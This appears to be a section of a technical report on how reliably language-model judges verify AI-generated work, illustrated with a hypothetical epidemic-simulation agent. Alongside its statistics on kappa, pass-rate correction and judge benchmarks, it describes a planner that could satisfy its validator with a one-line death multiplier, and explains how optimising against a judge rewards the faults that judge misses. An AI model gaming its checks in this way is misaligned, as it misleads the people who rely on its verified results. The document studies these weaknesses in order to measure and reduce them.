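A loop that keeps its highest-scoring version will usually overestimate how good that version is. Suppose a system writes 20 epidemic models that are equally good, with a true score of 70 out of 100. Each measured score also contains random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. Some models will be lucky and others unlucky, and the system will choose the luckiest. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected best score is

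70 + 5 × 1.87 ≈ 79

where 1.87 is the average maximum of 20 draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chosen model appears about 9 points better than it is. With five candidates the overestimate would be about 6 points, and with 100 it would be about 13.

A simulator without randomness gets the same score every time it runs on the same data, but luck still affects which models score well. For example, the reported death count for one week may be too low because a holiday delayed reporting, and some models will happen to match the dip. Scoring the models again on the same data cannot remove that advantage.

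Choosing the candidate with the best score is still worthwhile when the candidates really differ in quality. If their true quality also had a standard deviation of 5 points, the top scorer out of 20 would appear about 13 points better than the average candidate but would really be about 7 points better.

Resubmitting models until one passes creates a similar problem. Suppose a checker accepts 5% of wrong models and its mistakes are independent. If a loop submits up to 20 wrong versions and stops at the first PASS, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A PASS on the twentieth attempt is therefore weaker evidence than a PASS on the first, so a system should report how many versions it tried.

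The usual remedy is to score the final model on data that the loop did not use for calibration, feedback or choosing between versions. In the example with 20 equal models, the winner would average 70 on independent new data. For an epidemic model, a developer might hold back the last few months of data or the records of several states. If a poor score leads the developer to restart the loop, the next version must be scored on new data, for the reason Oreskes and colleagues gave.

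The same principle applies to software tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* accepts hidden checks for the final score, but advises against using their diagnostics to guide corrections unless the system will get equivalent feedback in real use. It also warns that a test with an incorrect expected value can push each revision further from the right behaviour. For example, if EpiAgent's validation agent wrongly expected boosters to lower every peak, its feedback could lead the planner to break a correct simulator.

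Testing on new data corrects for luck, but not for a judge that consistently misses the same fault. Asking that judge many times doesn't correct for this either. Cai and colleagues note that more sampling can reduce random variation while leaving a shared systematic error unchanged. Optimising against a judge rewards the faults it misses, because each round removes only the faults it detects. This can happen even if the agent has no intent to deceive and no way to alter its own tests.

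If the validation agent rejects a simulator because its boosters have no effect on deaths, the planner could model vaccination properly, with protection that wanes over time, or it could multiply deaths by 0.8 whenever a scenario includes boosters. Both versions might put the six scenarios in the expected order, and the second takes only one line of code. A check on the size of the effect might catch an implausible multiplier, but if the planner received the result, it could use a different number in the next version.

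## How is the reliability of a language-model checker measured?

Measuring how often a judge is wrong requires comparing its verdicts with more trustworthy ones, which may come from experts, exact tests or deliberately planted faults. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which the two agree, but a poor judge can still score high on it.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose an expert and a judge each review the same 100 epidemic models. Each accepts 90 of them, including 84 that both accept.

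| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert accepts | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Expert rejects | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge and the expert agree on 88 of 100 models. But if the expert is right, the judge accepted six of the ten faulty models, so its false acceptance rate is 60%. A program that accepted every model would agree with the expert 90% of the time and catch no faults.

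Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement is pₒ. The expected agreement, pₑ, is what the two would reach if each kept its acceptance rate but chose at random which models to accept. In this example both would accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of models and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the program that accepts everything scores.

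One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common wrong outputs are. A judge that accepts 95% of correct models and rejects 95% of wrong ones has a kappa of 0.90 if half the models are correct, but only 0.41 if 98% are. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because most items in its test sets have the same right answer. It reports raw agreement and two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which estimate chance agreement differently. Both alternatives would be misleading in the earlier example, because they score the judge (0.76 on PABAK and 0.85 on AC1) below the program that accepts everything (0.80 and 0.89). Anyone relying on a judge's verdicts needs its false acceptance and false rejection rates separately.

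### What a PASS is worth

The chance that an accepted model is correct also depends, as noted earlier, on how often the generator errs. Let p be the share of drafts that are correct, a the chance that the judge accepts a correct draft, and f the false acceptance rate. Correct drafts that pass make up p × a of all drafts, and wrong drafts that pass make up (1 − p) × f. The share of accepted drafts that are correct is therefore

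pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

With a = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a judge that reads 1,000 drafts gives these results:

| Drafts that are correct | Correct drafts accepted | Wrong drafts accepted | Accepted drafts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 810 | 20 | 98% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| 10% | 90 | 180 | 33% |

A draft that the same judge passes is much more likely to be correct if it comes from a good generator than from a bad one. When only a tenth of drafts are correct, reducing false acceptances helps far more than reducing false rejections. Accepting every correct draft would raise the share of passed drafts that are correct from 33% to 36%, while halving the false-acceptance rate f to 0.1 would raise it to 50%.

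### Redrafting until something passes

A generator that fails can try again, and with enough attempts something will usually pass. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a correct draft after up to N independent attempts:

(pa / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where s = pa + (1 − p)f

The second factor is the chance that the judge accepts at least one draft, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first is the value of a PASS, which does not contain N. With a = 0.9, f = 0.2 and a tenth of drafts correct, the results are:

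| Attempts allowed | Something passes | A correct draft passes | A wrong draft passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| 5 | 79% | 26% | 53% |
| 10 | 96% | 32% | 64% |
| 20 | over 99% | 33% | 67% |

More attempts make it more likely that the user receives a model, but in every row of the table, two thirds of the models received are wrong. That fraction falls only if a larger share of the drafts is correct. If feedback raised the share of correct drafts from 10% to 30%, and the judge's error rates stayed the same, a PASS would be right 66% of the time, up from about a third.

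In practice, repeated failure suggests that a task is hard, so a PASS on a later attempt is less likely to be right. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with 50% of drafts correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. A PASS on the first attempt is right 66% of the time. Most of the easy tasks have passed before the fifth attempt, so a PASS on the fifth is right only 44% of the time, and a PASS on the tenth only 35%.

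Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this pattern in short Python programs (*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, 2024). They let models retry until a program passed a basic set of tests, then ran a much more thorough set. Among the programs that passed the basic tests, the share that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. When they counted the harm of a wrong program as four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if attempts cost nothing. Some weaker models could not match GPT-4o's first attempt however often they retried, because too many of the programs that passed were wrong.

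Another common remedy is to ask the judge for several votes on each draft, but this can make a PASS less reliable. Suppose a judge accepts each correct draft 90% of the time. Of the wrong drafts, 30% are convincing, and the judge accepts each of these 80% of the time. It never accepts the other wrong drafts. With one vote, f, the share of wrong drafts accepted, is 24%. With a majority of many votes, the judge accepts all the correct drafts but also all the convincing wrong ones, so f rises to 30%. If half the drafts are correct, the share of passed drafts that are correct falls from 79% to 77%.

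Iyengar shows that extra votes lower the value of a PASS whenever they raise false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances. This happened with real judges on a set of mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. It did not happen on a set of graduate-level science questions.

### How much a clean audit proves

All these calculations need a value for f, and small audits leave it very uncertain. The verifier that Xue and colleagues built for ocean-engineering simulations accepted none of the 52 invalid programs in their audit. To see what that rules out, find the false acceptance rate at which 52 correct rejections in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

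(1 − f)⁵² = 0.05

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/52) ≈ 5.6%

With 95% confidence, the true false-acceptance rate is at most 5.6%. When a checker accepts no wrong items, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of wrong items tested. Vouch accepted none of the 202 wrong answers from the simulators of loan approval and similar processes described earlier, which gives a tighter limit of 1.5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% requires 299 wrong items with no false acceptances.

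The effect of a 5.6% rate depends on how often the generator writes correct programs. If only a tenth of its programs were correct, and the verifier accepted all of those, a PASS would be right 66% of the time.

The number of faulty items in an audit matters more than its total size. The expert in the first example reviewed 100 models, but only ten were faulty. The judge caught four of those ten, so in the long run it might catch anywhere from 12% to 74% of faults, at 95% confidence. Developers can get more faulty items by planting faults in correct models, though planted faults may be easier to detect than natural ones. The confidence limits also apply only to outputs like those in the audit, because a new generator may make different mistakes.

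### Correcting a pass rate

Sometimes the question is how many models in a large batch are correct, rather than whether to trust a particular one. The judge's pass rate is a biased answer, because it includes wrong models that passed and leaves out correct ones that failed:

observed pass rate = pa + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives the corrected rate:

p = (observed − f) / (a − f)

If a judge accepts 90% of correct models (a = 0.9) and 20% of incorrect ones (f = 0.2), and it accepts 41% of a batch, then about (0.41 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 30% of the models in the batch are correct. The corrected estimate can also be higher than the acceptance rate. If 95% of the models were correct, the same judge would accept only 86.5% of the batch.

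Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for judges, together with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in a and f as well as in the pass rate. If o is the observed pass rate among n models, and experts have labelled m₁ correct and m₀ wrong examples to measure the judge's error rates, the variance of the estimate is approximately

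[o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a − f)²

Suppose the judge has checked 1,000 models, and the experts have labelled 50 correct and 50 wrong examples. The 95% interval around the 30% estimate then runs from about 18% to 42%, or from 15% to 41% with Lee and colleagues' adjustment for small samples. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 wrong examples. Having the judge check a million models instead of 1,000 would narrow the interval only from ±12.4 to ±11.6 percentage points.

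An expert who labelled 100 models chosen at random from the batch, and ignored the judge, would do better, with an interval of about ±9 points. Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong outputs must be right more than about 85% of the time to beat using the same number of human labels alone, even if it gives unlimited verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

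The correction becomes unstable as a and f get closer, because it divides by the difference between them, known as Youden's J. If J is 0.7, an error of two points in the observed pass rate becomes an error of about three points in the estimate. If J is 0.1, the same two-point error becomes an error of 20 points.

Using error rates measured on another generator's work can be even more misleading. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Scored against the known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

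| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rates | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with one set of error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Correcting with shared error rates made the comparison worse than no correction and gave the wrong winner with apparent confidence. Using separate error rates avoided the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Ranking EpiAgent's possible planners by how often GPT-4.1-mini passed their simulators would require measuring that judge's error rates for each planner.

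### Combining many verdicts with a few human labels

Other methods use the human labels both as direct evidence about the batch and as a check on the judge. The simplest, prediction-powered inference, starts with the judge's pass rate for the whole batch and adds the expert's pass rate minus the judge's on a random sample that the expert has also labelled. If the judge accepts 41% of the batch and 44% of the sample, and the expert accepts 32% of the sample, the estimated pass rate for the batch is 41 + (32 − 44) = 29%.

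A refinement called PPI++ controls how much weight the judge gets:

estimate = expert's rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the batch − judge's rate in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the simple version, and with λ = 0 the judge's verdicts have no effect. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For a judge with a = 0.9 and f = 0.2, and about 30% of models correct, the best λ is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 30.2% in this example. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero, so its verdicts do little harm to the estimate. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ identified the right winner but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, three times the true lead.

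Lee and colleagues point out that these methods need a representative sample. If the labelled set contains a larger share of correct models than the batch does, prediction-powered inference is biased. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works in that case, as long as a and f are the same in the labelled set and the batch.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate p, a and f together by constrained maximum likelihood. An item that has both an expert's label and a judge's verdict falls into one of four groups:

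| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | pa | p(1 − a) |
| Wrong | (1 − p)f | (1 − p)(1 − f) |

Suppose a fraction p of the models are correct, and the judge accepts correct models with probability a and incorrect ones with probability f. The judge then accepts a model that has no expert label with probability pa + (1 − p)f. The method finds the values of p, a and f that make all the observed counts most likely. With few expert labels, this can give implausible error rates, so Shen and colleagues limit a and f to 75% intervals calculated from the labelled models. For instance, if the judge accepted 27 of 30 correct models, a must lie between about 81% and 94%. The intervals narrow as experts label more models.

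Tests of the method used toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers to estimate how often a language model fails. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, about as much as 10% more labels would. A second version, which groups items by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group, reduced the error by up to about 30%. Both versions helped most when labels were scarce.

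The drawback of limiting a and f to permitted ranges is some bias. If the range for either one excludes the true value, collecting more judge verdicts will not remove the resulting error. Shen and colleagues analysed this trade-off mathematically for fixed values of a and f, but not for ranges estimated from labels that the method then reuses. They also cover only PASS and FAIL, so the method would need to be extended to handle a verdict such as EpiAgent's WARN.

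### Consistent and wrong

Human labels are expensive, so researchers also measure properties of a judge that need none:

- **Test-retest consistency** is how well a judge agrees with itself when it reads the same item again. For numerical scores, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses the intraclass correlation, which compares differences between items with differences between repeated scores.
- **Position bias** is a tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. To measure it, researchers show each pair in both orders and calculate how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50%.
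- **Sensitivity to wording** is how often verdicts change when the instructions or the work are rephrased without changing their meaning.

Position bias, a tendency to favor the version shown first or the one shown second, matters when a judge chooses between two versions of a simulator. It differs from the flip rate, which is the share of pairs for which swapping the order changes the verdict. A judge that chose at random would have a flip rate of about 50% but no position bias on average.

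A judge can score well on test-retest consistency and still be wrong, because repeating a judgement reveals only random error. In *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a study of 21 judges, Qwen 3 8B had a near-perfect test-retest score of 0.992 but favoured one position in about 69% of comparisons.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two small language-model judges with nine human raters. The judges scored each of 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100.

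| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average difference from human score | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

Disagreement among the human raters cannot explain the low correlations, since the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. The more consistent judge was less accurate. Both judges were already old and small in 2026, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models, but the distinction between consistency and accuracy applies to any judge.

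More elaborate reliability statistics have the same limit. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) notes that Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a set of scores vary together, does not necessarily rank judges by accuracy. A judge's errors can even raise its alpha if they occur in clusters.

### Stress-testing a judge

Testing whether a judge reacts to the right things requires items that differ in known ways. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the research organisation RAND that creates such items by having a language model rewrite examples with known scores. A second model can check the rewrites, and a person can accept, edit or reject each one before the judge reads it.

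The tool makes some changes that should alter the verdict, such as rewriting an acceptable answer so that it clearly breaks the rules (the label-flip test). It also makes changes that should not affect the verdict, such as adding blank lines, spaces or indentation, paraphrasing the answer, or making it longer or shorter without changing its content. The tool also submits identical copies to test consistency and writes new examples for each level of a grading scale.

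Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges on three sets of written answers. One set contained student essays graded from 1 to 6. The other two, HarmBench and FORTRESS, tested whether the judges recognise harmful answers. The table shows how often verdicts matched the expected ones, averaged over the four judges.

| Test | Essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
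|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Layout changes (average of three) | 43% | 56% | 78% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Label flip | not tested | 63% | 50% |

No judge was reliable on every test. Dev and colleagues offer only thin evidence for their worrying conclusion that changes in layout, which has nothing to do with quality, harm reliability more than changes in wording. On FORTRESS, changes in wording did more harm. On the essays, the judges did slightly worse on identical copies than on reformatted ones, so layout may not have caused their errors there. The researchers also altered only ten items from each set to limit costs, so a single verdict could move a judge's score by 10 points.

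A fourth test used records of AI agents carrying out tasks in several steps. The tool edited 16 records to contain a violation and 16 to comply with the rules. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 26 of the 32 correctly. Claude accepted five of the 16 violations and wrongly rejected one compliant record, while Gemini accepted two violations and wrongly rejected four compliant records. With the same pattern of errors in checking scientific models, Gemini would let through fewer faults than Claude but cause more unnecessary revisions. The samples are too small to show that this difference would persist.

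The test items need checking too. GPT-4o wrote the 16 records with violations, and human reviewers had to edit 14 of them, mainly because the model's safety training interfered with the writing.

The same approach would work for EpiAgent's validation agent. A developer could take the results of a simulator that experts trust and reorder the scenarios, reformat the table or reword the descriptions, none of which should change a PASS. The developer could then swap two of the simulator's rates, remove waning immunity or make boosters implausibly effective, and count how many faulty versions still pass.

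## How reliably do language models judge other models' outputs?

Language models judge other models' work well when one answer is demonstrably right, but much less well when the verdict depends on expert judgement. In tests from 2026, the best models picked the correct answer from a pair about 96% of the time. But when asked which of two research proposals experts preferred, most did no better than guessing. Checking an epidemic simulator takes both abilities, because the checker has to catch definite errors, such as boosters entering an equation with the wrong sign, and also judge whether boosters could plausibly prevent 71% of deaths.

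### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 language models on three sets of paired answers. MT-Bench has 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers, labelled with the preferences of human experts. JudgeBench has 350 pairs on subjects such as mathematics and coding, labelled for objective correctness. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen answer and a rejected one. The table shows how well the verdicts agreed with the labels, measured by Cohen's kappa.

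| Benchmark | Lowest kappa | Highest kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human preferences) | 0.376 (GPT-5.4-mini) | 0.511 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| JudgeBench (correct answers) | 0.271 (Mixtral 8x22B) | 0.875 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| RewardBench (chosen and rejected answers) | 0.616 (Qwen 3 8B) | 0.898 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

People often disagree about which chatbot answer is better, so no judge could match every human preference label. The best judge's kappa of 0.511 on these labels therefore does not mean that it was wrong about half the pairs. On JudgeBench, where one answer is correct whatever readers prefer, the best judges came close to full agreement with the labels.

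Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human experts' choice on 85% of the MT-Bench pairs that the experts did not call a tie, but its kappa was only 0.51. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the difference, explains only part of it. If the three labels (first answer better, second answer better, or a tie) were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Ties probably account for much of the remaining difference, because the 85% excludes them.

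The judges differed far more on correctness than on preference:

| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Matched the correct answer, JudgeBench | Position bias, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 95.6% | 0.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 96.4% | 3.8 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.461 | 0.720 | 86.4% | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 81.2% | 8.3 points |
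| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.466 | 73.8% | 5.0 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 64.5% | 19.2 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 66.4% | 5.7 points |

GPT-4.1-mini, which handles verification and validation in EpiAgent, scored about halfway between chance and a perfect score on JudgeBench. Its job in EpiAgent may be harder, because it has to decide whether anything is wrong with the results of a single simulator rather than pick the better of two answers.

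Judges that ranked well on one benchmark often did not rank well on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Eleven judges moved by at least four places between benchmarks. Many of these moves mean little, because the MT-Bench scores are so close that a tiny difference can move a judge several places. Llama's fall is more serious, since its kappa dropped by 0.18 while those of most other judges rose. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top four throughout. How well a judge predicts which chatbot answers people like is therefore weak evidence of how well it will judge scientific models.

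Position bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Models from the same company could differ widely, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 12.5 points. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-5.4 was more biased than GPT-4o.

Swapping the order of the two answers also revealed errors without requiring knowledge of which answer was correct. On JudgeBench, the swap changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 38% of pairs and Llama's on 25%, but Claude Opus 4.6's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's on only 2%. If only one answer in a pair is correct and the verdict changes with the order, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so a flip rate of 38% implies that at least 19% of verdicts were wrong.

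Norman and colleagues found almost no bias toward long answers in 21 models, although early judges had a reputation for it. For every model, the correlation between the difference in the answers' length and the judge's choice was below 0.011. They caution that they measured this with only one judging prompt.

Their results may understate what current models can do. They switched off or limited the step-by-step reasoning of models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to keep the comparison fair, and newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, have since appeared. Among OpenAI's models, kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench, kappa stayed between 0.45 and 0.46 for the same three models, so this progress would not have shown up in a test of preferences alone.

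### How much the model and the prompt matter

A judge consists of a language model and a prompt that tells it what to look for. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) combined 37 models with five types of prompt to see which combinations agree with human labels. The judges read 534 items, most of them a question and a chatbot's answer, and judged such things as whether the answer encouraged harm, contained personal information or was true.

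The choice of model made a large difference. Seven of the 37 models failed the first stage because they could not reliably return a verdict in the requested format. The rest then needed an F₁ score of at least 0.85 for small models and 0.9 for larger ones. F₁ combines precision (the share of flagged items that deserved a flag) with recall (the share of items deserving a flag that received one). Qwen2.5 7B was the only model to pass among those with 8 billion or fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, whose count is a rough measure of its size).

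Biskupski and Kleber conclude that GPT-4o, several open models with at least 32 billion parameters and a few smaller ones agree closely with human labels when given a suitable prompt. Larger models were not always better judges, since Qwen2.5 14B did well while the larger Gemma 2 27B and Mixtral 8x7B failed.

Some prompts asked for a verdict directly, while others had the model reason step by step or reconsider its reasoning first. Which prompt worked best depended heavily on the model, so a developer who replaces the model behind a checker cannot assume that the old prompt will still work well. Even Prometheus 2, a model trained for judging, behaved unexpectedly with every prompt except the one its developers provided.

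These results provide limited evidence about scientific checking, even though the study covered many models. Only 68 of the 534 items tested factual correctness, and for those the judge could compare the answer with a reference. No such reference exists for a new epidemic model. One person wrote all the labels, so they may reflect that person's view of borderline cases. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were already old when the study appeared in March 2026.

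### Finding errors in data and papers

Scientific checking usually involves finding a few errors among many correct statements, so false alarms matter as much as missed errors. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) measures both for scientific data collected from published papers. In a controlled test where about 15% of the records were wrong, a language model found 72% of the errors and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the correct records.

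In that test, 84% of the records it flagged really were wrong. But the figure depends on how common errors are:

| Records that are wrong, out of 10,000 | Wrong records flagged | Correct records flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1,080 | about 210 | 84% |
| 200 | 144 | 245 | 37% |

If a judge's error rates stay the same, its flags could be mostly correct on a dataset with many errors but mostly false alarms on a dataset with few. People who review the flags may then start to ignore them.

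Combining the language model with fixed checks and comparisons between records raised the share of errors found to 81%. Most of the missed errors had produced plausible values. In an epidemic model, for example, a waning rate of 300% a day would stand out, but a rate of 0.5% a day might not, even if the source gives 0.3%.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found the same weakness in models that checked legal citations. The models caught nearly all the citations that named the wrong case. The hardest errors to catch were citations that named the right case but pointed to the wrong passage. The models found only 36.5–60.6% of these in court opinions and 51.5–82.7% in legal briefs. Higher recall also brought more false alarms on valid citations. The models often accepted a passage because it was on the right topic, even though it did not support the claim. A language model checking an epidemic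 model could make the same mistake if it accepted a recovery rate because the cited paper was about the right disease, even though the paper gave a different rate.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measures false alarms on whole papers. AI reviewers read clean copies of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, and a panel decided which of the reviewers' flags were clearly false. In astrophysics, fewer than 9% of flags were clearly false for every system except two based on open-weight models. In machine learning, the rate was below 10% for six of the other nine systems and ranged from 11.5% to 22.7% for the remaining three.

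Flags about mathematics were far less reliable than flags about general issues. Across the most capable systems, the panel judged 3% of general flags false, compared with 30% of mathematical flags in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Mathematical flags made up half of all false alarms. One possible reason is that papers omit steps that specialists can fill in, and a reviewer may mistake the omission for an error. Anyone who receives a mathematical flag should redo the calculation before changing anything.

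These percentages are shares of flags, not false rejection rates. GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags on the 15 machine-learning papers, almost nine per paper, and 12 were clearly false. A rule that rejected any paper with a flag would have rejected most or all of the papers, even though 91% of the flags were not clearly false. Most papers have something worth criticising, so a pipeline that turns criticisms into PASS or FAIL needs a rule for which ones are serious enough to block a model. EpiAgent's check of the flow graph had no such rule.

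The share of false flags can also be a misleading way to compare prompts. With a more structured prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 69 flags on the same papers, nine of them false. The number of false flags fell by a quarter, but their share rose from 9% to 13% because 59 other flags also disappeared. Whether the structured prompt was better depends on how useful those 59 flags were.

Researchers usually measure how many errors a reviewer misses by planting errors in papers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark with 100 errors planted in ten papers. The benchmark does not measure false alarms, and its author warns that planted errors may not resemble the ones found in real papers. Ideally, a benchmark would weight each type of error by how often it occurs naturally, but estimating those frequencies would require carefully checking a random sample of papers.

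The scoring may itself depend on a language model. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) covers 74 papers in subjects from number theory to genomics, and uses Gemini 3 Flash to help decide whether a review has found each planted error. In a test on 58 errors in mathematics papers, moving the threshold for a match changed the number of errors counted as found by at most one. The exact threshold therefore matters little, but the test would not reveal a mistake that Gemini made at every threshold.

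### Finding the first wrong step

A verdict on a long solution is more useful if it locates the mistake. In the usual test, the judge reads a mathematical problem with a numbered solution and either names the first incorrect step or accepts the whole solution. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) scores judges separately on correct and incorrect solutions. The judge must accept every step of a correct solution and name the first wrong step in an incorrect one, so it fails if it rejects an incorrect solution but names a different step. This rule suits a system that acts on feedback. If EpiAgent's feedback agent attributed a fault in the recovery term to the infection term, the planner might break correct code and leave the fault in place.

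Small error rates per step add up over a long solution. Suppose a judge detects 90% of wrong steps when it reaches them, and its mistakes on different steps are independent. The table shows how it would do on a correct nine-step solution and on a solution whose first error is in step six.

| Correct steps wrongly rejected | Correct solution accepted | Error in step six located |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 86% |
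| 2% | 83% | 81% |
| 5% | 63% | 70% |
| 10% | 39% | 53% |

To accept the correct solution, the judge must accept all nine steps. To locate the error in step six, it must accept the first five steps and then recognise the mistake. A judge that wrongly rejects one correct step in 20 would therefore reject more than a third of correct nine-step solutions. Making it more lenient would reduce these false rejections but let more wrong steps through. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* treats this tendency to accept or reject as a property of the judge, called strictness, and tries to control it by adjusting the model's internal activity.

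*Hard2Verify* (2025) is a benchmark of difficult mathematics in which human experts labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, an average of about nine steps each, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The experts marked 58% of the steps correct, so a judge that accepted every step would agree with them that often but find none of the 780 errors. Mistakes tended to appear in the middle of a solution, after several sound steps, so a judge that formed its opinion from the opening would often be misled.

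The experts counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct, as mathematicians do with proofs. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only four of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. A judge that gave each solution a general mark for quality could easily rate such work too highly. It could overrate a simulator in the same way, because one wrong flow can ruin the projections even if the other flows are right.

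### Judging research proposals

Some research decisions, such as which of two studies is more worth doing, have no answer that anyone can look up. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could predict experts' choices between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

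Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They estimated human accuracy by checking how often that researcher's preferences agreed with the scores of others who had not taken part in the same discussion, which was 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 reached 60%, and the other 18 models scored within the range expected from guessing.

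Even the 60% may be partly luck. On 92 pairs, a judge that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%. If 19 judges guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average. Some evidence suggests Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. With more reasoning effort, its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% on the pairs, and from 46% to 58% in a separate test where it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved with effort in both tests.

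Baig and colleagues identified two causes of the models' errors. The first was position bias. Some models changed their stated probability by up to 25 percentage points when the proposals swapped places. The second was giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. The judges had been told not to focus on this, but when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations were based on it. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. EpiAgent's validation agent could make a similar mistake if it rewarded a simulator for mentioning everything in the scenario, whether or not the mechanisms worked.

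The human labels also have limits. Nobody carried out the proposed studies, so the labels record opinions about their value, not their results. Before discussion and filtering, other researchers agreed with a given preference only 53% of the time. The 77% applies to pairs chosen because one expert saw a clear difference. Those pairs should have been relatively easy to judge, which makes the models' scores look worse. Choosing pairs this way also left much of what the researchers disagreed about out of the benchmark.

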